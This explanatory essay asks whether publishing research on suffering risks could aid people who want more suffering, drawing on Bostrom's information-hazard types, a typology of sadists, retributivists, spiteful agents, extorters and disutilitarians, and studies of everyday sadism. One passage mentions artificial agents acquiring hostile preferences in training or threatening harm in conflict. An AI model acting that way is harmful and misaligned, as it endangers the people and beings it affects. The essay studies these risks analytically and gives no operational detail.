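# Information hazards in research on suffering risks: could it encourage people who want more suffering?

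## Suffering risks and the worry about publishing research on them

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. A few dozen researchers, many of them from the effective altruism movement (whose members try to use evidence and argument to do the most good), study how such suffering could come about and how to prevent it. They publish much of this work openly, and some of it concerns people who would cause suffering on purpose. The worry is that such people could find in it a motive, an idea or a means of pressure that they would otherwise lack, which would increase the danger the research is meant to reduce.

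### What counts as an s-risk

A common definition of suffering risks (s-risks), from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor (2016), is risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* opens with this definition. Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) explains that "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. It also gives a simpler version, which requires the suffering to vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. The choice between these versions matters because, if the future holds far more individuals than the past, total suffering could exceed that of all history even if most lives go well.

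The likelihood of s-risks therefore depends a good deal on how they are defined. *S-risks*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats vastly more suffering than before as a real possibility because there may be so many more individuals. People often have in mind outcomes so bad that human extinction would be preferable. The profile's guess is that these are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself.

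Under either definition, even factory farming is too small to count as an s-risk. Farms and slaughterhouses killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, by the Center on Long-Term Risk's count, but an s-risk has to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, as Baumann (2018) points out in *A typology of s-risks*. Researchers cite factory farming as a much smaller precedent for how s-risks could arise.

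S-risks also differ from existential risks, which threaten to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cut off its potential. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe but would contain no suffering. A rich, long-lived civilisation that depended on huge numbers of suffering artificial minds would be an s-risk. Whether it would also be an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is.

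### Three ways it could happen

The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann co-founded, sorts s-risks by what brings the suffering about.

An agential s-risk comes from an actor who causes harm on purpose, such as a cruel dictator who gets hold of technology far more powerful than any past tyrant had. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing something else, such as a cheap product or knowledge, when the most efficient way to get it involves suffering on a vast scale. Factory farming already works like this, and a future industry could do the same with many more victims. A natural s-risk arises without any agent. An example would be animals on a great many planets living with hunger, disease and predation, as wild animals do on Earth, though Baumann would count this as incidental if humans had carried the animals there. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying of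 the three, since there is no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear.

The worry about publishing applies mainly to agential s-risks, because the concern is that a reader might want to do harm or use the prospect of it. Baumann lists several motives for doing harm: pleasure in others' pain, hatred of an out-group, and the wish to see wrongdoers punished without limit. He also notes that one side in an escalating conflict might threaten a terrible outcome to make the other side yield, even if it doesn't want suffering for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk extends the category to artificial agents, which might acquire hostile preferences in training or inflict harm as a tactic in a conflict with other systems.

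Baumann presents all such scenarios as informed guesses. He says that the known examples might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest coming from mechanisms nobody has thought of. He keeps each scenario short because a vivid example sticks in the mind and comes to seem more typical than it is. Although he doesn't do this to guard against dangerous readers, it also leaves out detail that they might have used.

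### Who does the research

80,000 Hours estimated in a 2022 profile that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on reducing s-risks. The number may have changed since, though nothing suggests that it has changed by much.

Two organisations focus explicitly on s-risks, according to Baumann's FAQ. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity. According to its *Transparency* page, it began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that stopped operating in 2025. It studies the worst outcomes that advanced AI could lead to, above all how powerful AI systems might come into conflict and how to get them to cooperate, and it makes grants through a fund. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the organisation sought $400,000 in donations to meet its target budget for 2026.

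The other is the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann set up with the philosopher Magnus Vinding, according to Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*. It focuses more on ethics. 80,000 Hours describes the center's work as research into the moral views that would give s-risks more weight, along with practical ways to reduce them. Independent writers also publish essays on their own sites or on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion board. Groups such as Animal Ethics and the Sentience Institute contribute less directly, by arguing for moral concern for all beings that can feel.

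Published work on suffering risks consists mostly of introductions, classifications, moral arguments and lists of open questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the notes for a conference talk by Max Daniel, is written for people new to the idea. Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* makes a book-length case for taking worst outcomes seriously, and the Center for Reducing Suffering gives it away as an e-book and in a limited number of printed copies. Some of the work appears in academic journals, including Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025). It weighs astronomical suffering against extinction, personal disasters and the loss of future good, partly because measures against one of these risks may increase another.

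The practical proposals in this literature are fairly sober, and include AI systems less prone to destructive conflict, political institutions that reward compromise, and norms against gambling with large-scale suffering. People in the field publish free books and beginners' guides to attract newcomers, and 80,000 Hours lists movement-building alongside research as one of the field's two main activities. This effort to reach more readers makes it harder to answer the worry by saying that hardly anyone reads the material.

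### Suffering-focused ethics

Many of these researchers hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. On milder versions, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also brings a much greater amount of good. On stricter ones, such as negative utilitarianism, some suffering is so bad that no amount of good elsewhere can make up for it. A related view, the Asymmetry, holds that it is bad to create a life with more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create a happy one.

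People can work on s-risks without accepting any of this. Almost everybody agrees that involuntary suffering is bad, other things equal, and someone unsure which moral theory is right may prefer a cause that nearly all the theories endorse. Someone else may think the field is so neglected that an extra researcher achieves more there than in a crowded one.

Baumann's FAQ describes Althaus's way to frame the choice between working on s-risks and preventing extinction, which multiplies two ratios. The first is how many units of happiness a person thinks it takes to morally outweigh one unit of suffering. The second is how many units of suffering that person expects the future to contain for each unit of happiness. The higher the product, the stronger the case for working on s-risks. If someone sets the first ratio at 10 and expects one unit of suffering for every hundred of happiness, the product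 is 0.1, so the future looks good on balance and preventing extinction takes priority. If the first ratio is 1,000 instead, the product is 10, which favors working on s-risks. A gloomy forecast also raises the product, so a person with ordinary values may end up working on s-risks too.

### From the wrong kind of friend to the wrong kind of reader

By 2019, s-risk researchers had begun to worry about the effects of their own writing, though at first their concern was readers who want to reduce suffering rather than those who want more of it. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) asked people who write about s-risks to consider what their least sophisticated reader might conclude. They feared that a reader who shares the goal of reducing suffering might become convinced that the future will be bad on balance and act alone, against everyone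 else's wishes, perhaps by trying to bring about human extinction. They knew of no actual case of such aggression, and thought that an attempt would probably fail or backfire, and plausibly leave more suffering than before.

That reader wants less suffering and draws a terrible conclusion from it. Althaus and Baumann (2020) come closer to the case of a reader who wants more. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, they discuss whether future genetic technology could make sadistic and psychopathic traits rarer, and they concede that merely raising the possibility of selecting for or against personality traits "might inspire misuse". Their leading example is a regime that breeds out rebelliousness, but they still recognise the essential point that a proposal for keeping dangerous people from power could be useful to such people.

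The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper. According to the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry, which summarises the paper, it means a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case against publishing runs as follows.

1. Some actors want more suffering, or could come to want it.
2. Publication can strengthen that wish.
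3. Publication can also supply an idea or a means of pressure that these actors would otherwise lack.
4. Some of these actors could gain the power to act on a large scale.
5. The risk added in this way exceeds the risk that the research removes.

Researchers who work on agential s-risks cannot easily reject premises 1 and 4, because their case for the work relies on them. Althaus and Baumann wrote their essay because they believe that people with sadistic and psychopathic traits exist and often rise to power. If nobody wanted more suffering, or if nobody who wanted it could act on it at scale, publishing would carry little danger, but there would also be much less reason to study deliberate harm. A defence of this research therefore has to challenge a different part of the argument.

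Premises 2 and 3 describe different ways of reaching the same result, so refuting one does not refute the other. An essay might make no reader crueller and still give a usable idea to someone who was already cruel. Another might contain no usable ideas but make large-scale cruelty look like a cause to join. The premises also call for different evidence. Whether texts strengthen a wish for suffering depends on how reading affects people, while whether they supply ideas depends on what the actor already knew and how soon he would have thought of the rest or found it elsewhere.

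The means of pressure in premise 3 can appeal even to someone who has no desire for suffering. A person who makes a threat in a conflict wants the concession and would rather not carry the threat out. For this part of the worry, a weaker premise than premise 1 would be enough. Proof that sadists are extremely rare would answer the fear about motives and most of the fear about ideas, but it would leave the fear about extortion largely unanswered.

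Premises 1 to 4 show only that publication carries some risk, and premise 5 can be false even if the others are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open research raises the chance of a deliberate catastrophe by one in a million by reaching malicious readers, and lowers it by three in a million by leading to safeguards. Premises 1 to 4 are then all true, and publishing is still the right thing to do. Malicious readers would also mostly affect agential s-risks, whereas the research may help reduce incidental ones too.

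Nobody has measured how much this research reduces the risk of extreme suffering, or how much it might encourage people who want more of it. 80,000 Hours guesses that the worst outcomes are probably very unlikely, but this doesn't settle whether to publish. A low starting probability leaves less risk for the research to remove, and it also means that even a small increase caused by a malicious reader would be proportionally large. The answer may also differ between texts, since a field that does far more good than harm can still include an essay that should not have been published.

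## What an information hazard is

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

An information hazard is a risk, so a text can create one even if nobody misuses it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explainer from a group concerned with existential risk, gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous but later turns out to be safe. The paper still created a hazard when it came out, because people could judge it only by what they knew then. The explainer's author added in the comments that the risk is of some harm, not net harm, so information can be hazardous and still well worth publishing.

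The information also has to be true. Bostrom excludes false information because the ways it causes harm are often obvious. For example, someone who believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe may take it. He also excludes orders, such as a dictator's proclamation of an invasion, because they cause harm by commanding people rather than informing them. A manifesto that simply urges its readers to be cruel would not count for the same reason.

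An information hazard can harm the person who learns the information or other people. A spoiler harms only the person who hears it, while the plans for a weapon can harm people who have never seen them. The harm doesn't have to be intended. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which adopts Bostrom's definition, includes the case of a diagnosis that distresses the patient. The term "mal-information" is narrower and covers genuine information that somebody shares in order to hurt, according to the summary of Wardle and Derakhshan's work in *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019). A researcher who publishes a warning about s-risks isn't sharing it in order to hurt, whatever a reader later does with it.

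### Types by form

Bostrom classifies information hazards both by the form in which the information is communicated and by its effect. A single text can fall under several types in each classification.

In a data hazard, specific data create the risk. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The s-risk equivalent would be a document with enough technical detail for a capable reader to follow.

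An idea hazard needs no such detail. Bostrom writes that the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be enough guidance for a suitably prepared developer, and that seeing somebody else succeed can also help. In s-risk research, an example would be a paragraph noting, without instructions, that some future technology could serve a person who wants suffering, or that threatening a terrible outcome would give someone leverage.

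A text can create an attention hazard without containing a new idea. Someone who wants to do damage must search among countless methods. In Bostrom's example, a public debate that focuses on defence against viral attacks may suggest to an adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. An s-risk text could create this hazard by collecting published scenarios and marking some as especially bad. Good defensive work increases the hazard because an accurate list of the greatest vulnerabilities is also the most useful one to an attacker. Clumsy secrecy can also increase it. Bostrom notes that Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He argues that attackers could pick up such signals but doesn't cite one who did.

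A template hazard comes from something that people can copy as a whole. Bostrom mentions a firm's processes and structure, which a competitor might imitate, and bad role models, whom people may come to resemble without noticing. In s-risk research, an example would be a detailed portrait of a cruel leader or movement, because readers could pick up ways of behaving and organising from it as well as facts.

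Fiction can also pose an evocation hazard, a form of information hazard in which the danger comes from how something is told. A vivid description can trigger mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

### Types by effect

An ideological hazard is information that leads someone astray because of what else they believe or don't know. In Bostrom's example, a man called Bob believes that a scripture is literally true and that he must do whatever it commands, but he doesn't know that it contains a command to drink sea water. Telling him about the passage would harm him, even though the information is true. An s-risk text could have this effect on a reader who already thinks that some group deserves punishment without limit and learns from the text that technology might one day make this possible. Another example would be the well-meaning reader whom Vollmer and colleagues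 feared, who decides that humanity should die out.

Role-model hazards affect the reader's character. Bostrom's example is Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which he writes was followed by a wave of suicides among young men across Europe. A text about s-risks would pose this hazard if it made a person who causes suffering look impressive, perhaps only because the author wanted him to be frightening.

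An example of a temptation hazard is a recovering alcoholic reading a vivid account of a famous wine. He already wants to drink, and the account makes it harder for him not to. The s-risk counterpart would be a text that describes suffering at length and reaches someone who enjoys the thought of it but has so far kept this in check. Temptation requires a wish the reader already has, whereas a role model might give him a new one. So if sadistic wishes are rare, few readers could be tempted in this way, but more might still be influenced by a bad example.

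Bostrom's second list also includes the most obvious danger, the enemy hazard, in which an adversary becomes stronger by learning something. The less obvious commitment hazard is relevant to extortion, where the harm depends on the victim's knowledge because a threat only works if the victim learns of it. A person who has read at length about terrible outcomes may find a threat of one easier to believe. If so, keeping the text away from malicious people wouldn't remove all of the danger, because well-meaning readers could still become easier to extort.

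### Four invented texts

The types are easier to judge when applied to particular texts. These four texts are hypothetical, though some are closer to real work than others.

| Text | Main form | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essay arguing that sadistic rulers are a long-term danger | Attention, sometimes idea | Enemy |
| Ranking of the worst possible outcomes | Attention | Enemy |
| Technical account of how one of them could be produced | Data | Enemy |
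| Horror novel set in such an outcome | Evocation, template | Role-model, temptation |

The essay mostly draws attention to something found in any history of the twentieth century, but its remedies are riskier. Proposing ways to keep sadistic people from power also tells those people what to expect. A remedy may also contain an idea that could itself be misused, as Althaus and Baumann conceded about selecting for personality traits.

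The ranking could be a hazard even if every scenario in it has already been published, because it saves an adversary some searching. How much it saves depends on the ranking criterion. A list ordered by severity might help an adversary choose a goal or a threat, but he would still have to find out which outcomes he could bring about. He wouldn't have to do that if the list were ordered by feasibility. If any of the scenarios is new, the ranking is also an idea hazard.

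The technical account is the clearest case of an information hazard, and the furthest from what the field publishes. If it contained an error that kept the method from working, the faulty part would not strictly be an information hazard, because it wouldn't be true. But a reader would still learn that somebody thought it could be done, and a capable reader might correct the mistake.

*S-Risks and Information Hazards* (2025), a blog post, presents its writer's own horror fiction as a dramatisation of s-risks. Such fiction could excite readers with its vividness, give them a villain to copy, or strengthen a wish for more suffering that they already have. But the story is made up, and Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information.

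### The restriction to true information

Bostrom's example of a role-model hazard is a novel, and readers can be affected by its hero, Werther, without believing he existed. So either the example doesn't fit the definition, or a novel conveys true information in some sense.

The case of Bob suggests one such sense. The scripture's command to drink sea water is presumably false as a moral claim, but Bostrom remarks that Bob is harmed by a different, true piece of information, which is that the scripture contains the command. It is likewise true that a novel contains a certain scene. But every text, even one full of lies, gives true information about its own contents, so on this reading the restriction to true information would exclude nothing. The comparison also gets the mechanism wrong, because Bob drinks on the scripture's authority, while a reader can find a villain fascinating whether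 or not the book has any authority.

It seems better to consider the parts of the novel separately. If the plot rests on an idea that would work in the real world, that idea is true information and can be an idea hazard. The characters and the vividness fall outside the definition, but they would be most likely to make a reader want suffering. Bostrom's definition therefore fits the fear that s-risk texts supply ideas much better than the fear that they strengthen a wish for suffering, because a text can strengthen a wish without informing anyone of anything.

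A commenter on the Convergence Analysis explainer made the more basic objection that people often can't tell whether information is true. The commenter asked how someone who isn't a nuclear specialist would know that a weapon design is flawed, and added that the line between true and false isn't clear for self-fulfilling prophecies. Both points apply to s-risk writing. Baumann's scenarios are guesses about the future, so nobody can check before publication whether they are true. A prediction that people will make a certain kind of threat could come true because somebody read it.

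Restricting the term to true information is defensible as a choice of topic, since everyone knows that falsehoods do harm and it is useful to have a term for the less familiar danger. But true and false information can be hard to separate once an idea spreads. In a companion post, Convergence Analysis proposed the wider concept of "memetic downside risks", meaning unintended harm from the way ideas change over time. The concept covers false claims, moral claims and plans as well as true information. The group thinks that simple and striking versions of an idea tend to prevail, though it calls many of its claims speculative. One of its examples is 80,000 Hours, which recommended earning money to donate as one strategy among many and found that people mistook this for its main message. After a few retellings, a careful paper on when threats are dangerous could become the false claim that threats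 always work. That claim might tempt more people than the paper would, and Bostrom's definition wouldn't cover it because it is false.

An older scheme makes the novel easier to classify. In *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, the philosopher Müller (2006) distinguishes between known falsehoods, "corrupting" information, which may damage the character of people who take it in, and "dangerous" information, which people could use to do wrong. His examples of corrupting information include depictions of cruelty, so the novel would presumably count as corrupting and the technical account as dangerous. Müller considers it debatable whether corrupting effects occur, and he opposes censorship on such grounds as long as the harm is uncertain.

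### Infohazards and exfohazards

People often shorten "information hazard" to "infohazard", and some use either term only for knowledge that harms the person who has it. The blog post about horror fiction, for example, is subtitled "Why Some Knowledge Destroys the Knower".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, wants to reserve "infohazard" for this narrower meaning, information about which a person would say "Don't tell me that", such as the ending of a book she is halfway through. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022), he contrasts this with a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. The knowledge wouldn't harm an ordinary person, who might even profit by selling it, but society would be better off if nobody had it. He thinks the word has picked up strange, mystical connotations from the narrower use, and he doesn't want them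 to carry over to information that is dangerous in a more mundane way. He considered the term "sociohazard" for such information before settling on "exfohazard".

One commenter objected that people in biodefence do use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, and that the narrow sense is quite uncommon in their experience. The commenter thought it fair to let Bostrom and the people who use the word in their work keep it. The same commenter had once proposed "cognitohazard" for knowledge that harms the knower, but that hadn't caught on either. The question remains unsettled on LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* topic page keeps the broad definition, but also lists posts from 2022, 2023 and 2025 with "exfohazard" in their titles.

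An s-risk essay could be a hazard in both senses, since it might distress one reader and help another do harm. A content warning helps with the distress because readers who would be upset can avoid the essay, but it gives malicious readers no reason to stay away and might attract them.

"Exfohazard" also doesn't quite fit s-risk texts. Yudkowsky means information that benefits the average person who hears it, but a ranking of worst outcomes would not benefit most readers personally and might help only a very few. Bostrom's wording covers such a ranking, because one agent who could do harm with the information is enough.

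Convergence Analysis worried that people might apply the label to almost anything. Its explainer advises against calling all of biological research an information hazard, and a reader had wondered whether all basic research would count, which would make the concept vacuous. The group suggests using the term only where there is a specific reason to expect a risk, and "potential information hazard" otherwise. The technical account meets that standard, and the ranking probably does too, since one can describe what a malicious reader would take from each. The general claim that s-risk research might encourage sadists describes only a potential hazard until someone explains which text would affect which reader, and how.

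This distinction isn't sharp, because an inventive critic can think up a misuse for nearly any text, and the group gives no test of how plausible the misuse must be. The reader who had worried about basic research suggested trying to quantify how far a piece of work is from a concrete risk.

### Size and the decision to publish

None of these labels indicates how large a hazard is. A spoiler and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon are both information hazards. Bostrom writes that he doesn't try to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and that a considered view on policy would require knowing this. He mentions that efforts to think about a risk, such as existential risk, might do more harm than good. He adds that one likes to believe such work reduces the risk on balance, but he gives no estimate.

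He ends with two opposite attitudes and doesn't choose between them. In the first, universities would give up their unconditional devotion to truth and consider which fields to promote, leave alone or impede. Outsiders would help decide, because scholars are biased in favour of their own subject. In the second, inquiry stays free and society accepts the resulting harm. He suggests that the strongest reason for the second attitude may itself be an information hazard, because norms of truth-seeking are fragile and convenient exceptions could weaken them. He also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

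Müller derives from his categories the rule that spreading a piece of information is wrong if every use of it would be wrong and there is no other reason to spread it. His example is a way to kill all life on Earth at once. Few s-risk texts would meet this condition. The essay on sadistic rulers has an obvious good use, and the ranking could help people decide what to prevent. Even the technical account might help somebody design a defence.

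Whether to publish a text that has both good and bad uses depends on how likely each use is and how much is at stake. The EA Forum entry on information hazards points out that it also depends on moral views, such as whether new knowledge is good in itself. Counting the types of hazard a text falls under can't replace this judgment. The novel falls under four types and the technical account under two, but publishing the technical account would almost certainly be worse.

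## Who might want more suffering

The case against publishing depends on there being someone who wants more suffering, or could come to want it, and who has some chance of acting on that wish at a large scale. Researchers have mostly studied this wish separately from the power to act on it. They also don't all define "sadist" the same way, so evidence about sadists in one study doesn't always apply to those described in another.

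### Five kinds of actor

The s-risk researcher Jim Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, defines sadism as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering", possibly only in certain contexts. A sadist in this sense wants suffering for its own sake but doesn't have to enjoy it. Buhler gives the example of an avenger who thinks somebody deserves to suffer, tries to make it happen and finds the result fair, but takes no pleasure in it. Althaus and Baumann define sadism as deriving pleasure from inflicting pain, which would exclude this avenger. Buhler's definition seems more useful for thinking about s-risks, because victims suffer just as much whether or not the person enjoys it, and someone who gets no pleasure from watching has less reason to limit the harm to victims he can see.

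An unconditional sadist wants suffering whoever the victim is, while a retributivist wants it only for people he considers guilty or for members of an enemy group. Many people believe in proportionate retributive punishment, and they aren't the concern here. If both actors were convinced that their intended victims were innocent, only the retributivist would lose interest. The difference between them shrinks as the retributivist considers more people guilty. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a short forum post, points out that a fanatic's "wrongdoers" may include everybody who doesn't share his ideology, which is most of humanity.

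A disutilitarian wants more suffering on principle. Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness it adds and how much suffering it removes, whereas he counts suffering as good and happiness as bad. He is an unconditional sadist by Buhler's definition, even though he might find cruelty sickening to watch and still think it right. To be consistent, he would have to count his own agony as a good thing. Someone who enjoys tormenting the person in front of him may be indifferent to a million strangers far away, but a disutilitarian cares about total suffering, so the strangers matter far more to him. Since s-risks are defined by their scale, this makes him the most worrying of the five in theory.

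Spite is slightly different from sadism. Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, quotes an informal definition from Macé and colleagues (2023), on which an agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. A man who breaks a promise to a dead friend purely because the friend had cared about it is acting out of spite, even though nobody suffers. Buhler also lists signs of sadism without spite. Such a sadist might be happy to hurt people who consent to it, have no interest in thwarting a being that he thinks has preferences but no feelings, or insist on checking that the suffering really happened.

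Buhler suspects that the vast majority of spiteful-looking acts mix spite with sadism, as when people eat more meat in front of a vegetarian because they enjoy how much it upsets her. He still wants to distinguish the two because some spite may be useful. Others are less likely to bully an agent that is disposed to retaliate, so one might want less sadism in the world without wanting less spite.

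An extorter values suffering only as a threat. He gets everything he wanted if the victim gives in at once, while a sadist would be disappointed. The two are harder to tell apart if the victim refuses, because the extorter then has a reason to carry out the threat, so that people believe his next one. He also benefits from looking like someone who would enjoy doing it.

| Actor | What he wants for its own sake | A case that sets him apart |
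| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional sadist | Suffering, whoever the victim is | An innocent stranger will do |
| Retributivist | Suffering for the guilty or the enemy | He loses interest if the victim is innocent |
| Spiteful agent | That others don't get what they want | Thwarting someone who never finds out will do |
| Extorter | None of it; he wants a concession | He is satisfied if the victim gives in |
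| Disutilitarian | As much suffering as possible in total | He counts his own suffering as a gain |

### Evidence that people want others to suffer

Plenty of behaviour looks sadistic but isn't. Buhler uses bullfighting as an example. A spectator might enjoy a bullfight because he finds it impressive and has little empathy for the bull. In that case, he would enjoy it just as much if the bull felt no pain.

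Buhler thinks some psychological questionnaires miss this distinction. One item on the Short Dark Tetrad, a test of four "dark" personality traits, is "Watching a fist-fight excites me". An item on the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale is "I have humiliated others to keep them in line". Someone could agree with the first because they like fights and with the second because they like being obeyed.

Other items seem better to him, such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment" and "I enjoy seeing people hurt". He writes that a substantial number of respondents in various surveys agreed with such statements, but gives no percentages. His list of good indicators is also a bit too broad. It includes "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", which fits a passing temper as well as sadism, and "People would enjoy hurting others if they gave it a go", which is about the respondent's view of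 other people.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because they measure what people do. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports two experiments, one involving bug-killing, that tested whether a mild, non-criminal form of sadism exists alongside psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Buckels's thesis, *The pleasures of hurting others*, includes the bug-killing experiment and defines this "everyday sadism" as a tendency to take pleasure in others' suffering.

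The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* describes a first experiment in which researchers recruited 71 people for a study supposedly about "personality and tolerance for challenging jobs". Each participant had to choose one of four unpleasant tasks. They could kill bugs themselves, assist the experimenter in killing them, scrub dirty toilets, or put up with the pain of ice water. People who scored high on sadism chose to kill bugs more often than the others did. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because 71 people split among four options leaves small groups, and a person might choose the bugs only because he finds toilets worse.

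The second experiment is more informative. Participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud white noise. When this took no effort, people with high scores on any of the dark traits were more likely to do it unprovoked. In another condition they first had to complete a boring task, crossing out letters in a Latin text, to earn the chance. The British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"* reports that only the sadists bothered. They were also the only ones who turned the noise up once they realised that the opponent wouldn't fight back, according to UM Today, the University of Manitoba's news site. ("Only" presumably means that sadism was the only trait that predicted this behaviour, and not that every other participant refrained.)

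The boring task matters because it separates wanting harm from not minding it. A callous person may press the button if it is in front of him, but he has no reason to do tedious work for the chance. Buckels concludes that sadists have an intrinsic motivation to make innocent people suffer, even to their own detriment. That fits Buhler's definition well, but people who turn up the volume on somebody who won't retaliate might instead be seeking dominance. Buhler notes that the psychologist Lucy Foulkes distinguishes enjoying a victim's suffering from enjoying power over him. The harm was also only a loud noise, and wanting to inflict that doesn't show that someone wants anything on the scale of an s-risk.

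There is more evidence for retributivists, or at least for the impulse behind them. Buhler quotes Jackson and colleagues (2019), who cite economic games in which people take revenge even when they will never meet the offender again, which they would have no reason to do if they only wanted to deter future wrongs. Jackson and colleagues also cite research showing that people who decide how severe a punishment should be pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another. But they mention that people feel better about revenge when it has improved something, so at least some avengers seem to want more than pain. And players in economic games normally take revenge by costing their partners money, which could equally be spite.

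A more alarming result is support for endless punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay published under Althaus's name, reports a survey that asked 1,084 people whether humanity should create a hell, if none exists, where the wicked would suffer terribly forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, so anyone who meant these answers literally would favour an s-risk.

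It is hard to say how many respondents meant their answers literally. If the sample was split evenly among the six countries, each had about 180 respondents, and 12 percent of those is around 22 people, so any national figure could easily be off by five points. It is also easy to consign unnamed evil people to a hypothetical hell. Some respondents may have been affirming a religious belief about justice and would have been horrified by a proposal to create such a place. But requiring three consistent answers weeds out many careless ones, and the essay reports roughly comparable patterns for similar questions. Even if nine in ten of these respondents would back out, about one or two people in every hundred would not.

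Extorters exist, but it is less clear whether they would threaten suffering on a vast scale. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people are probably less opposed to making threats than the average person. They cite a study in which Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy all correlated with the use of "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment, though these are much milder than threats of catastrophe.

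This evidence supports the premise that some actors want more suffering, though mostly for particular victims. Buhler believes that almost everyone has weak forms of sadism. Althaus and Baumann also say that slight sadistic tendencies are common, such as enjoying a political opponent's mishap, but that only a few people would enjoy watching torture. None of these studies measures how many people want enormous numbers of innocent strangers to suffer. The proportion could be tiny, but one in a million people worldwide would still be about 8,000.

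### Disutilitarianism as a doctrine

Buhler lists many manifestations of sadism, from public torture to deliberately ruining other people's video games, but documents no real person or group that subscribes to disutilitarianism. He was looking for cruel behaviour, not moral theories, so this doesn't prove that none has ever existed. Disutilitarians are in theory the most worrying actors, but there is less evidence that they exist than there is for any other kind.

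Some real doctrines come fairly close to disutilitarianism. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes Christian theologians, including Thomas Aquinas and Jonathan Edwards, as saying that the blessed in heaven will be happier for seeing the torments of the damned. This is a principled defence of eternal suffering by thinkers many people have taken seriously. But these theologians belong with the retributivists, because they think the damned deserve to suffer. They also count the happiness of the blessed as a good, which a disutilitarian would have to deny.

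According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, some political fanatics invert morality in another way, by treating compassion as a weakness and violence as a virtue. But they generally expect the result to be a utopia for their own side.

True disutilitarians would be rare, because a movement that sought as much misery as possible for its own members and their children would struggle to attract anyone. A lone eccentric could still adopt the view, and so could someone who already enjoys cruelty and wants a theory to justify it. An essay on s-risks would therefore have almost no existing disutilitarians to help. But disutilitarianism is a set of ideas rather than a craving, and people can pick up ideas by reading. If writing about s-risks could create any of the five actors from nothing, it would most likely be this one. Whether reading has effects of that kind is a separate empirical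 question.

### Malevolent people in power

People who want suffering do limited damage unless they gain power. Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often do. They define malevolence as markedly high levels of sadism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism, and they think many dictators fit, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot and Saddam Hussein. They say such people might even be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Machiavellians and narcissists tend to be obsessed with gaining power or fame, and a willingness to deceive or betray can help them get it, especially in unstable countries without the rule of law, where people unwilling to murder are at a disadvantage.

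They also think that such people are hard to spot. The usual tests are interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie on both. Psychologists have mostly studied people who were diagnosed or convicted, and someone with good self-control may never come to their attention. *Reimagining malevolence*, a forum primer on the subject, similarly suggests that highly violent people may matter relatively little in the long run because others tend to jail or kill them. The people who blast strangers with noise in a laboratory are perhaps not the ones to worry about, since a careful sadist with political ambitions would have good reason to choose the dull task instead.

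Althaus and Baumann themselves give several reasons to doubt the link between leaders' personalities and atrocities. Historians and journalists may see dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good, which would make the link look stronger than it is. Power may corrupt people who weren't especially malevolent before. Instability might produce both dictators and atrocities. Althaus and Baumann also call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors, such as war and totalitarianism, "fairly weak", and are only somewhat confident in the connection. But they note that some people who rose within autocratic systems, such as Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, went on to govern comparatively well, which at least suggests that it matters who is in charge.

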